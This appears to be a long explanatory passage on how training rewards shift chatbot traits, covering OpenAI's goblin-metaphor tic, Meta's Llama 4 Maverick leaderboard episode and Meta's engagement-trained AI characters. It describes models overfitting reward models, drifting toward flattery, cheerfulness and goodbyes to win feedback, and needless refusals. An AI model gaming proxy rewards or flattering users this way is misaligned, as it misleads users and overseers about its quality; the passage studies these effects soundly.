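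Goblin metaphors resemble reward-seeking in that both can be rewarded in many kinds of task. A creature metaphor can go into an answer about chemistry, tax or computer code, so a reward that favours it across most datasets will keep reinforcing it, whereas a joke about chemistry is rewarded in only a few. But there is no sign that the models were reasoning about their reward. *Physics of RL* distinguishes reward-seeking from behaviour that scores well without the model reasoning about the score, and the goblin metaphors almost certainly belong with the latter. Nobody has published an analysis of the goblin training in Van der Weij and colleagues' terms. It would require the average scores with and without the creature words at each stage of training, and OpenAI has released only the share of datasets in which the difference was positive.

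The stage of training may matter a lot. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which hidden traits passed to small Llama and Qwen models through a judge's scores, on tasks as simple as producing numbers. In one setup, the alignment between the training signal and the trait went from +0.26 to −0.38 during training, yet the trait still transferred. Auditing the rewards at a single point could therefore give the wrong sign.

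Another side effect in the same experiments came from a technical choice about how to calculate the reward. One model's answers shrank to about 30 characters by step 80 when the reward was summed over all the tokens (word fragments) in an answer, but stayed at about 79 characters, close to their original length, when it was averaged per token.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To check whether training had also changed the model's answers without that prompt, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, both with the prompt and without it. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

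Goblin mentions can rise by the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt and still be far more common with it. If mentions rose from 20 to 80 per thousand answers with the prompt and from 0.25 to 1 per thousand without it, both rates would have quadrupled, but the rate with the prompt would be 80 times the rate without it. The habit could therefore spread to every setting while two thirds of the mentions still came from answers with the Nerdy prompt.

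The selection formula above can't explain the second of these increases. It treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change where the reward is absent. But a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt tends to make it more likely after others. In the simplest case, training adds a fixed amount to the word's log-odds everywhere, which multiplies a small probability by the same factor in every setting. OpenAI's observation looks much like that case, as if the model had learned little about when to use the playful style.

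Mentions would also have risen in both conditions, and roughly in proportion, if some other part of the training had favoured creature words regardless of the prompt. The audit is evidence against this, since the Nerdy reward was the signal that stood out, but it compared only scores within reinforcement learning. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the Nerdy reward and see whether goblin mentions still increased in ordinary answers. It has not reported such an experiment, and it says the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

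### How the model's own answers came back as examples

The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning. Developers often reuse answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as fine-tuning examples, because good answers are expensive to write by hand. If the Nerdy reward had put goblin metaphors in some of those answers, the next round of fine-tuning would teach the model to imitate them, even with no reward attached and possibly no Nerdy prompt. OpenAI says preference data can spread a verbal habit in the same way.

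OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that contained "goblin" and "gremlin". The same investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Reusing a model's outputs as training examples lets the effect accumulate from one model to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reinforcement learning always multiplies the frequency of a particular word by 2.75, and that fine-tuning makes each new model use the word as often as its examples do. Some of the examples come from the previous model, and the others use the word at its original rate. The table shows how common the word becomes, with the original rate set to 1.

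| Share of examples written by the previous model | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 5.2 | 8.5 |

With no reuse, the reward raises the word's frequency from the same starting point each time. With 20% reuse, the frequency levels off at just under five times the original. Above about 36% (1/2.75), it keeps climbing with every generation until the word is no longer rare. A team that looks at each model separately would see the same reward each time and might not understand why goblins kept appearing more often.

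The starting point matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally. Geodesic, a research group that studies models just before heavy reinforcement learning, uses a toy model to illustrate what it calls "rich-get-richer dynamics". The factor p in the selection formula has the same effect. For a given bonus, a habit that starts out ten times as common gains about ten times as many additional uses.

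OpenAI showed that the tics were present in the fine-tuning data, but it did not measure how much they contributed. To find out, it would need to fine-tune the same model on the data with and without the creature examples and compare the results.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers then dropped. If former Nerdy users had then seen goblins mentioned at the same rate as other users, mentions across ChatGPT would have fallen by about two thirds. Retiring the personality did not change the model, so its ordinary answers kept any tendency to mention goblins that it had learned in training.

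The company also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered users the Nerdy personality, yet it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy responses out of the comparison. This is the clearest sign that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. It doesn't show which route was more important, because OpenAI did not say how much of GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning had used the faulty reward.

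OpenAI's employees noticed the creatures as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, asked the model to draw a unicorn with text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Language models struggle with such drawings, so the picture may have been just a bad unicorn.

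It was too late to retrain the model, so OpenAI added a standing instruction to Codex. The instruction, which The Decoder quotes in full, forbids the model to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

| Fix | What it changed | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | Removed the setting with by far the most mentions | The habit in other settings |
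| Removing the reward signal | Stopped further encouragement in later training | Models already trained, and examples already collected |
| Filtering the training data | Kept later models from imitating the tic | Models already trained |
| The instruction in Codex | Discouraged the words in one product | The underlying habit of GPT-5.5 |

The invented example above shows why a developer should make both changes to training together. The third model in the bottom row is at 8.5 times the original rate. If the developer removes the reward but keeps reusing answers for half its examples, the next two models will still be at about 4.7 and 2.9 times the original rate. If it filters the examples but keeps the reward, the rate falls to 2.8 and stays there. Only making both changes returns it to 1 straight away. OpenAI expected its measures to make goblins less likely to appear too often or in the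 wrong place, but its April account contains no mention rates for a model trained with both changes.

Cruder filters also remove more useful examples. A filter that deleted every example mentioning an animal would remove biology lessons and children's stories along with the tics. As the frog example shows, a person or another model has to check how each word is used.

OpenAI published a short command that starts Codex with the goblin lines removed from its instructions, for people who wanted "to let the creatures run free". OpenAI meant this as a joke, but the command also let outsiders run an experiment they could not run on the GPT-4o update. Anyone could give GPT-5.5 the same tasks with and without those lines and count how often it mentioned creatures. This would show how strong the trained habit was and how well the instruction suppressed it.

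### What a countable word can reveal

The goblin metaphors did no serious harm. They are useful to researchers because a computer can count them in millions of answers without judging any of them, whereas measuring flattery requires someone to decide whether the praise was deserved. Hardly anyone wants goblin metaphors in answers about subjects such as tax law, so a sudden rise there is easy to recognise as a fault.

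Because the few words involved were so unusual, OpenAI could trace their spread through the users' settings, the reward scores and the fine-tuning examples. A slight increase in warmth across all of a model's answers after training for a friendly personality would be harder to trace, because a developer could attribute it to dozens of other changes in the same update. The goblin result makes it more plausible that rewards for warmth or encouragement also affect answers outside the personality they were meant for.

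Those traits would not necessarily leak to the same extent. A stray metaphor rarely makes an answer less accurate, so the other reward signals would have done little to discourage it. Flattery often conflicts with accuracy, so a well-weighted reward for correct answers should limit it to some degree. But broad traits might spread further than a single word, because many different rewards and examples can reinforce them.

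OpenAI had no automatic check that would have caught the goblin metaphors, even though they were easy to count. The company contrasts them with faults that show up as a falling test score or a jump in a training metric. The first warning came from users who disliked the model's manner, and the count began only because one researcher had noticed a funny word. Those users had complained in November that the model was overfamiliar, a trait that can't be found by searching for a single word. In its account, OpenAI doesn't explain where the overfamiliarity came from.

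## Llama 4 Maverick and the chatbot leaderboard (2025)

The clicks and choices that OpenAI trains on are private, so outsiders can't check which traits attract them. LMArena, a public website for comparing chatbots, collects similar choices and publishes some of them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and companies soon cited its ranking when they released new models. In April 2025 Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with a high score from the site, but the score came from a different version than the one people could download.

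### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, point out that ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some meet stronger opponents than others. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula used to train reward models from preference data. Here it gives one score to each chatbot instead of one to each answer. On the site's scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, and a 70-point lead means winning about 60% of votes.

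Visitors may check the facts or run the code before they vote, but nothing requires them to.

### The two Mavericks

On 5 April, Meta released two open-weight Llama 4 models, which anyone could download and run. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick scored 1417 on LMArena. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), this put it in second place, above GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's small print described this version as "optimized for conversationality".

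LMArena then added the released version to the site. By 12 April it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). That rank is less bad than it sounds, because neighbouring models often had very similar scores. Even Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below some older models.

LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer than its opponents', with more formatting and frequent emojis. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users noticed the released version lacked this expressive style. Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, gives the example of a user who asked the experimental version what time it was. It replied with several bulleted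 options, bold text and emojis, though a model without a clock could have said in one line that it didn't know.

LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Meta's spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken the site's rules. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

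In Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast interview from the same month, Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that ranked near the top, and that the released version had not been tuned that way. He said optimising too much for such rankings had "led us astray" because it had not produced the assistant that people used most or liked best. Meta would instead rely on what users of its own assistant said they wanted and on their "revealed preferences". Both are also proxies, and revealed preferences are close to the engagement metrics that had misled Facebook.

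Meta wanted the experimental version to be conversational, but probably nobody there wanted it to write a page of formatted text instead of saying "I don't know". In its announcement, Meta described Maverick's post-training in some detail but not what it had done differently for the experimental version, so outsiders can't tell which traits Meta intended and which emerged because voters liked them.

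### Holding style constant

The site's operators already knew that style won votes. In 2024 they had tried to explain why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low. Their answer, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), was a method called style control, which adds measures of style to the ranking formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each β is a model's score before conversion to the site's points. The four z terms compare the two answers' length and their numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. For length, z is a normalised version of

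(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The regression estimates the βs and the γs together from all the votes, so each γ measures how much a stylistic difference changes the odds of winning with the models' scores held fixed.

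Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is usual with normalised measures, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins about 56% of votes, equivalent to about 43 points on the leaderboard.

In this invented example, model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and both use the same amount of formatting. The table shows how A's lead depends on how much longer its answers are than B's.

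| A's extra length | Lead without style control | Lead with style control | A's expected win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 points | 70 points | 60% |
| One unit | 70 points | 27 points | 54% |
| Two units | 70 points | −16 points | 48% |

In the last row, A wins most of the votes but ranks below B once style control removes the advantage of length. The method works only because the difference in length varies from one contest to the next. If A's answers were always longer than B's by the same amount, it would be impossible to tell from the votes between them whether people liked A's length or its content.

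On the real leaderboard, style control moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed in first place.

LMSYS also ran the regression without length, and the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so when length is left out, much of its effect is attributed to lists. The effect of any other omitted trait, such as confidence, could also be attributed to the traits that are included.

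With style control, the experimental Maverick dropped from second place to fifth, with 1307 points. The 110-point difference from Meta's advertised score probably overstates the effect of its style. Style control recalculates every model's score, and Maverick would presumably have fallen more than three places if the other leaders had not lost points too. It still ranked far above the released version, which was 32nd without style control. The comparison is rough because only one of the two ranks includes style control, but it suggests that differences other than length and formatting also mattered to voters.

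### Cheerfulness and emojis

Later in April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* tested whether tone also influenced votes. A Google model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The regression then included tone and emoji count alongside length and formatting.

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.238 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
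| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Number of emojis | −0.004 |

The experimental Maverick fell in the ranking again, as did Grok-3, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Voters preferred cheerful answers, but tone affected votes much less than length did. The emojis that people mocked don't seem to have won votes by themselves, although they may have helped an answer count as "very positive".

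The effect looks larger in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these figures don't control for length, and enthusiastic answers may also have been longer or come from better models. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. The company, now called Arena, attributes this to visitors who had asked the chatbot to insult them.

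Tone is hard to separate from content. In one published example, a user asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The model replied that this had never happened and that the question was nonsense, and the classifier labelled the reply "very negative". Corrections often sound negative, so a reward for cheerfulness could also discourage a model from correcting its users.

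### Twenty-seven private versions

A company can also exploit voters' tastes without training on their votes, by entering many versions of a model and publishing the one that does best. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, examined 2 million contests between 243 models and found that some companies did this on a large scale. Meta had 27 unnamed versions on the site in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 between January and March. The companies did not have to publish the scores of the versions they dropped. The paper's later conference abstract adds that the provider with 27 versions then released one model publicly, which ranked second.

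Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how much this practice helps. Singh and colleagues simulated it but gave inconsistent figures, reporting a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points from testing 10 in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, LMArena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores between versions and that this assumption determined the result. LMArena ran its own simulation with identical versions and, in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, reported a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That gain disappears as new votes come in.

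The two sides were largely measuring different things. Some of a model's score is luck, because it depends on which visitors and prompts the model gets. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the ranking formula gives a standard error of about 6 points. A company that entered 27 identical copies and published the highest-scoring one could expect a score about 13 points too high, consistent with LMArena's figure.

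But a company tests versions that differ. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the best of 27 would score about 60 points above the average version, and nearly all of that lead would remain if new votes were collected. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. That is true if "best" means most popular with the site's visitors. If visitors like long and cheerful answers, the winning version will tend to give them, much as OpenAI's A/B test favoured the flattering version, HH.

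Singh and colleagues also tried the practice themselves. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlapped in both cases, so these trials show how noisy the ranks are but are weak evidence of how much a company gains by selecting among versions.

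The researchers also tested the effect of training on data from the site. When they raised the share of such data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test whose prompts resemble the site's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result does not establish how people would vote.

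Many of these researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its main product. LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could enter as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. It also said it had published results only for publicly available models, but the experimental Maverick had held second place when developers couldn't download it. Willison thought LMArena's first reply missed the main point, that hiding the losing scores gives companies a reason to game the ranking.

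In its longer reply, LMArena promised to state openly that every company may test several versions, to mark which models it has retired, and to label some new scores "provisional". A score would get this label if the company had tested more than ten versions at once, and would keep it until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes would help correct a score that was high by luck, but would not address the selection of versions that suit voters' tastes. The plan did not include the researchers' first recommendation, to publish every tested version's score permanently. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) introduced a rival leaderboard that also uses style control.

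### Is style part of quality?

Style control doesn't show whether voters are wrong to reward style. LMSYS wrote that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it", and a clear layout does make a long answer easier to use. Longer answers can also be better, since a model that works through a problem step by step writes more and is more likely to be right. The regression may attribute some of that improvement to length, in which case style control would lower the model's score too much.

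Critics answer that style often wins votes from people who haven't checked the content. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. One vote went to an answer that invented a line of Dorothy's from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge sells human judgements of its own. Some of its disagreements may also have been matters of taste, so the 52% is not a rate of factual error. Replacing the voters with a language model doesn't obviously help. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared the preferences of model judges with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation.

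LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials. One such trial could show visitors either a short or a long version of the same answer, with a factual error planted in half of each, and compare the votes lost to the error with the votes gained from the extra length. If a long answer with an error beat a short correct one, style would be influencing votes more than accuracy.

Neither style control nor the sentiment version adjusts for agreement with the user. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, the site's voters rewarded agreement when users made unjustified moral or interpersonal claims. A model could therefore give short, plain answers without emojis and still gain votes by telling such users they were right.

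## Meta's AI characters, trained for engagement (2024–2026)

Zuckerberg wanted Meta to learn from what people do with a product instead of from leaderboards. Another team at Meta was already training chatbots in roughly that way. Its product lets people create, share and chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. The product goal was to make these characters "engaging". *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team pursued that goal through 15 versions of one model between January 2024 and April 2025. It is the fullest public account of how a company trains a chatbot for engagement.

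### Breadth and depth

The team used two engagement metrics, both calculated over a seven-day A/B test:

breadth = average, over all users, of (days with any engagement / days in the test)

depth = total engagement / number of users with any engagement

Total engagement appears to mean messages sent, although the paper defines it only as an aggregate that can't be negative. Someone who chats on three days out of seven counts as 3/7 in the breadth average, whether they send one message or a hundred on each of those days.

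Depth can be misleading because it leaves out everyone who stayed away. Suppose 50 light users send 10 messages each in a week and 50 heavy users send 30 each, so depth is 20. If a new version drives away all the light users, depth rises to 30, although total messages fall from 2,000 to 1,500. Breadth would drop, so a team has to read the two metrics together.

*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examines Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, and finds that the people with the longest sessions came back less often than average, while those who came back most often had shorter sessions. This is a correlation, so it's unclear whether long conversations put people off.

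Nie and colleagues write that they could not optimise these metrics directly because the metrics are non-differentiable. No formula connects the model's weights to what users do over the following week, so the team could not calculate which small change to the weights would raise engagement. Reinforcement learning can work without such a formula, but it requires a score for each answer. Engagement is measured per user, a week later, and by then the user may have read dozens of answers, any of which could have brought them back. The team therefore trained on predictions of how engaging a single answer was, using them as a proxy for engagement, which was already a proxy for a good product.

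### The training cycle

After launch, the team released a new version every three to six weeks. Each cycle began with a sample of recent conversations. The team filtered them for safety and privacy, removed near-duplicates and limited any one character to 3% of the sample. At least 10% of the sample consisted of opening turns, because first impressions strongly affect whether people stay.

Trained annotators then read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible answers, and ranked the answers by how engaging they were. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor answers. The team discarded some pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, to keep the models trained on these rankings from learning to prefer longer answers, as LMArena's voters tend to.

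Next, the team trained reward models, which it called preference models, on these choices. One scored each answer separately, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and another compared two answers directly. The results suggest that "engaging" is largely a matter of taste. In a test with three annotators per pair, the first kind of model predicted about 71% of the choices on which all three agreed. Against one randomly chosen annotator's label for every pair, its accuracy was about 60%, barely better than before training.

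The preference models also went out of date quickly. A model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted only 50.3% of the choices in October's live-chat data, no better than chance. The chatbot also did better when the team ran reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of older conversations, with depth 10.6% higher and breadth 1.6% higher.

A second group of models predicted user signals, or what users did after reading an answer. The team tried five signals: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, reacting with a heart, clicking thumbs-up, clicking thumbs-down, and writing feedback.

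The chatbot's own training had three stages:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The team generated several answers to each sampled prompt and kept the highest-scoring one if it passed a threshold, a method called rejection sampling. The model, which started as Llama 3.1 70B, learned to imitate these answers along with safety examples and Llama's original training data.
- **Direct preference optimisation.** This trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The team used a small set of pairs for urgent fixes to safety and style.
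- **Reinforcement learning.** The reward came from the preference model that scored each answer separately. The team later switched to an algorithm that learns from the scores of all the answers to a prompt, not just a better and a worse one, and this raised breadth by 1.5% in an A/B test.

Reinforcement learning changed only the last answer in a fixed conversation and did not simulate later turns. This made it harder for the model to learn tactics whose benefits come many turns later.

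The choice of prompts could also have shifted the model's traits. The team first considered training on the prompts whose answers scored worst, but long conversations tended to score low whatever their quality. That selection would have included role-play and romantic prompts four times as often as it should. The team instead chose the prompts whose answers varied most in score.

### Results of eight launches

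Meta launched the product in July 2024 and then deployed eight more versions. The table shows how much each engagement metric changed compared with the version in use at the time. The last two columns show how often a preference model scored the new version's answers higher than the old one's, on prompts from users and from internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred on user prompts | Preferred on internal prompts |
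|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions beat the baseline on both metrics. In their results table, seven versions beat it on each metric separately, but only six beat it on both, because V8 lost a little breadth and V12 lost depth. Four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14) improved both metrics by more than the margin of error. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions.

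If every gain had lasted, the eight results would compound to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth, but these totals probably overstate the effect of training. In V9 Meta let users ask characters for pictures, and in V10 characters began sending them unprompted. The team credits pictures with a 1.7% rise in breadth in V9, that version's entire gain, and calls them the main driver of engagement in V10. The V9 and V10 gains came largely from a new feature, so they are weak evidence about the appeal of the characters' conversation.

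### The version that failed

V12, from November 2024, is the clearest example of Goodhart's law in the project. The preference model scored its answers to user prompts higher than those of any other version, but people sent fewer messages and came back no more often. On internal prompts, the same kind of check scored the previous version higher. Nie and colleagues concluded that V12 had overfitted, learning to produce answers that scored well on the kind of conversation the reward model was trained on, including answers that the reward model overrated.

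The loss of depth was small and barely outside the margin of error, but a team relying on the preference model's results on user prompts would have expected V12 to be its best version yet.

The team then decided that a new version should win less than 65% of these comparisons, and ideally about 60%. According to the paper, V13 to V15 kept to this limit, but V14 won 68.1% on user prompts and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. V11 had also exceeded the limit and done well. The gap between the two kinds of prompt separates V12 from the others more clearly, since it was 27 points for V12 and at most 11 for any other version. But there was only one failure, so either rule could fit by coincidence.

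### What happened to the characters' style

The paper's text and its results table give different pictures of how the model's traits changed.

| Trait | According to the text | According to the results table |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | Fairly stable, at about 50 to 65 tokens | Fell from 67.8 tokens in V8 to 44.8 in V15 |
| Answers with emojis | Rose sharply in V11 and V12, then fell after a correction | 20.2% in V10, 15.9% in V11 and 16.7% in V12, with no later figures |
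| Needless refusals of users' requests | Fell from over 20% to under 5% | Fell from 48.8% in V9 to 20.4% in V15 |

Different test prompts might account for some of these differences, which the paper doesn't explain. The direction is the same for refusals, which became less common. According to the table, answers became about a third shorter after launch, whereas LMArena's votes would encourage longer ones. People chatting with a character on a phone may want replies closer to text messages.

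A drop in needless refusals is an improvement only if the model still refuses what it should. Nie and colleagues describe automatic safety checks and adversarial testing before each launch, but they don't publish the rate of harmful answers, so readers can't compare it with the falling rate of refusals.

The characters also picked up verbal tics. "OMG" appeared in 4.1% of answers, "LOL" in 3.3% and "mind blown" in 3.2%. The team wrote a program that removed overused phrases from the training data and prompts, which cut their use in real conversations by 60%. The characters also often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, because the reward model favoured English answers. Extra preference data reduced this from 75% to 1.5% of cases on a deliberately hard test.

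Nie and colleagues looked for the source of the emojis by removing them from answers before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the conversations in the training prompts, since language models imitate the style of earlier turns. That is plausible, but the reward model could still have favoured excited wording, which tends to come with emojis. Running the same training on prompts without emojis would help distinguish the two explanations.

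The model also lost some skill outside conversation. V7 scored 50.5% on a set of difficult mathematics problems and 66.6% on a set of short programming tasks, while Meta's standard model of the same size scored 68% and 86%. Later versions did better at mathematics, but by V14 the programming score had dropped to 55.8%. These losses may matter little for a product meant for chatting.

### Hearts and goodbyes

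Nie and colleagues found the user-signal models unsuitable as rewards in reinforcement learning. People often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a useful clarifying question and click it after the final answer, so a reward based on thumbs-ups favours long answers over questions. Many thumbs-ups also come at the end of a conversation, among thanks and compliments, and Nie and colleagues compare the resulting bias to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some topics also attract more positive reactions than others, and a model can predict a reaction from the user's mood earlier in the conversation without judging the latest answer.

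The team kept only two signals, whether users continued the chat and whether they gave a thumbs-up, and used them as extra scores when choosing fine-tuning examples. Annotators' preferences remained the main reward.

Another Meta team had argued for the reverse in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), objecting that expert annotators follow guidelines that may not match what ordinary users want. The team trained on heart reactions to Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of its messages, but new users who gave more on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week. Thumbs-ups predicted this slightly less well.

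The team trained a reward model to estimate the chance that an answer would get a heart. It then trained three versions of the assistant, weighting helpfulness and safety the same in each but hearts differently, and compared them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, compared with the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
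| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while the length of its answers hardly changed. It also learned to say goodbye, because messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to get a heart. People often leave a heart when they finish a conversation. In one example, the assistant answered a greeting by telling the user it had been nice chatting, and in another it kept saying goodbye to someone typing gibberish.

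Hearts were so rare that a 28% increase meant only 28 more per 100,000 answers. Goodbyes rose by about 2,080 per 100,000 answers. Even if each goodbye doubled an answer's chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would raise the number of hearts by only about 2%, so most of the increase probably came from the warmer tone. Removing the goodbyes would leave that larger trait shift in place.

Han and colleagues considered the version with the smaller weight a healthy balance, and they state in their introduction that the method maintains helpfulness and safety. But the helpfulness score fell by about 4% in that version and 16% in the version with 28% more hearts. The heart model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so accuracy depended on the other rewards.

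Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Rewarding the model for continuing the conversation would probably have made it ask more, since questions invite replies. Hearts and continued chats are both reasonable proxies for an enjoyable assistant, but training on hearts led this model to end conversations.

### Chai's earlier experiments

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, friends and mentors, tested training a chatbot on users' behaviour in 2023, before Meta did. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes the test, which used GPT-J, a small language model by today's standards. For every message, GPT-J wrote four possible answers, and a reward model chose which one the user saw. The researchers left GPT-J's weights unchanged while the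 reward model was in use.

The reward model learned from labels based on users' behavior, so users didn't have to rate anything. In the main experiment, one label recorded whether the user kept chatting, another whether the user accepted the answer without requesting a new one, and a third whether the user did both. Chai followed new users for 30 days and compared each version with the same chatbot without a reward model.

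| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a new answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The experiment measured retention, the share of users still active after a given time, but the reward model did not learn to predict it. The label that produced the longest conversations produced the smallest gain in retention. Of the three versions, the one with the best retention ranked second in conversation length.

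Irvine and colleagues did not report how the chosen answers differed from the rejected ones in tone or content, so the trait shift is unknown. Their main metric also left out the users one might worry about most, because it counted only conversations with up to 100 messages. The team set this limit because a few conversations were so long that the average never stabilized. On one day in October 2022, 1.2% of conversations had more than 500 messages and 0.1% had more than 5,000.

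### What a seven-day test leaves out

Meta's tests ended after a week, so unlike Chai's 30-day test, they couldn't show whether people stayed for a month. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular use to form. A seven-day test may therefore end around the time a new user's relationship with the chatbot begins.

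The best evidence on the following weeks comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama 3.1 70B, the model Meta's characters started from. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions friendly and eager for a relationship and others cool and formal. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

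In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. If the decline was steady, a test covering only the first week's five sessions would have shown an average advantage of about 10 points, more than twice the advantage at the end of the month.

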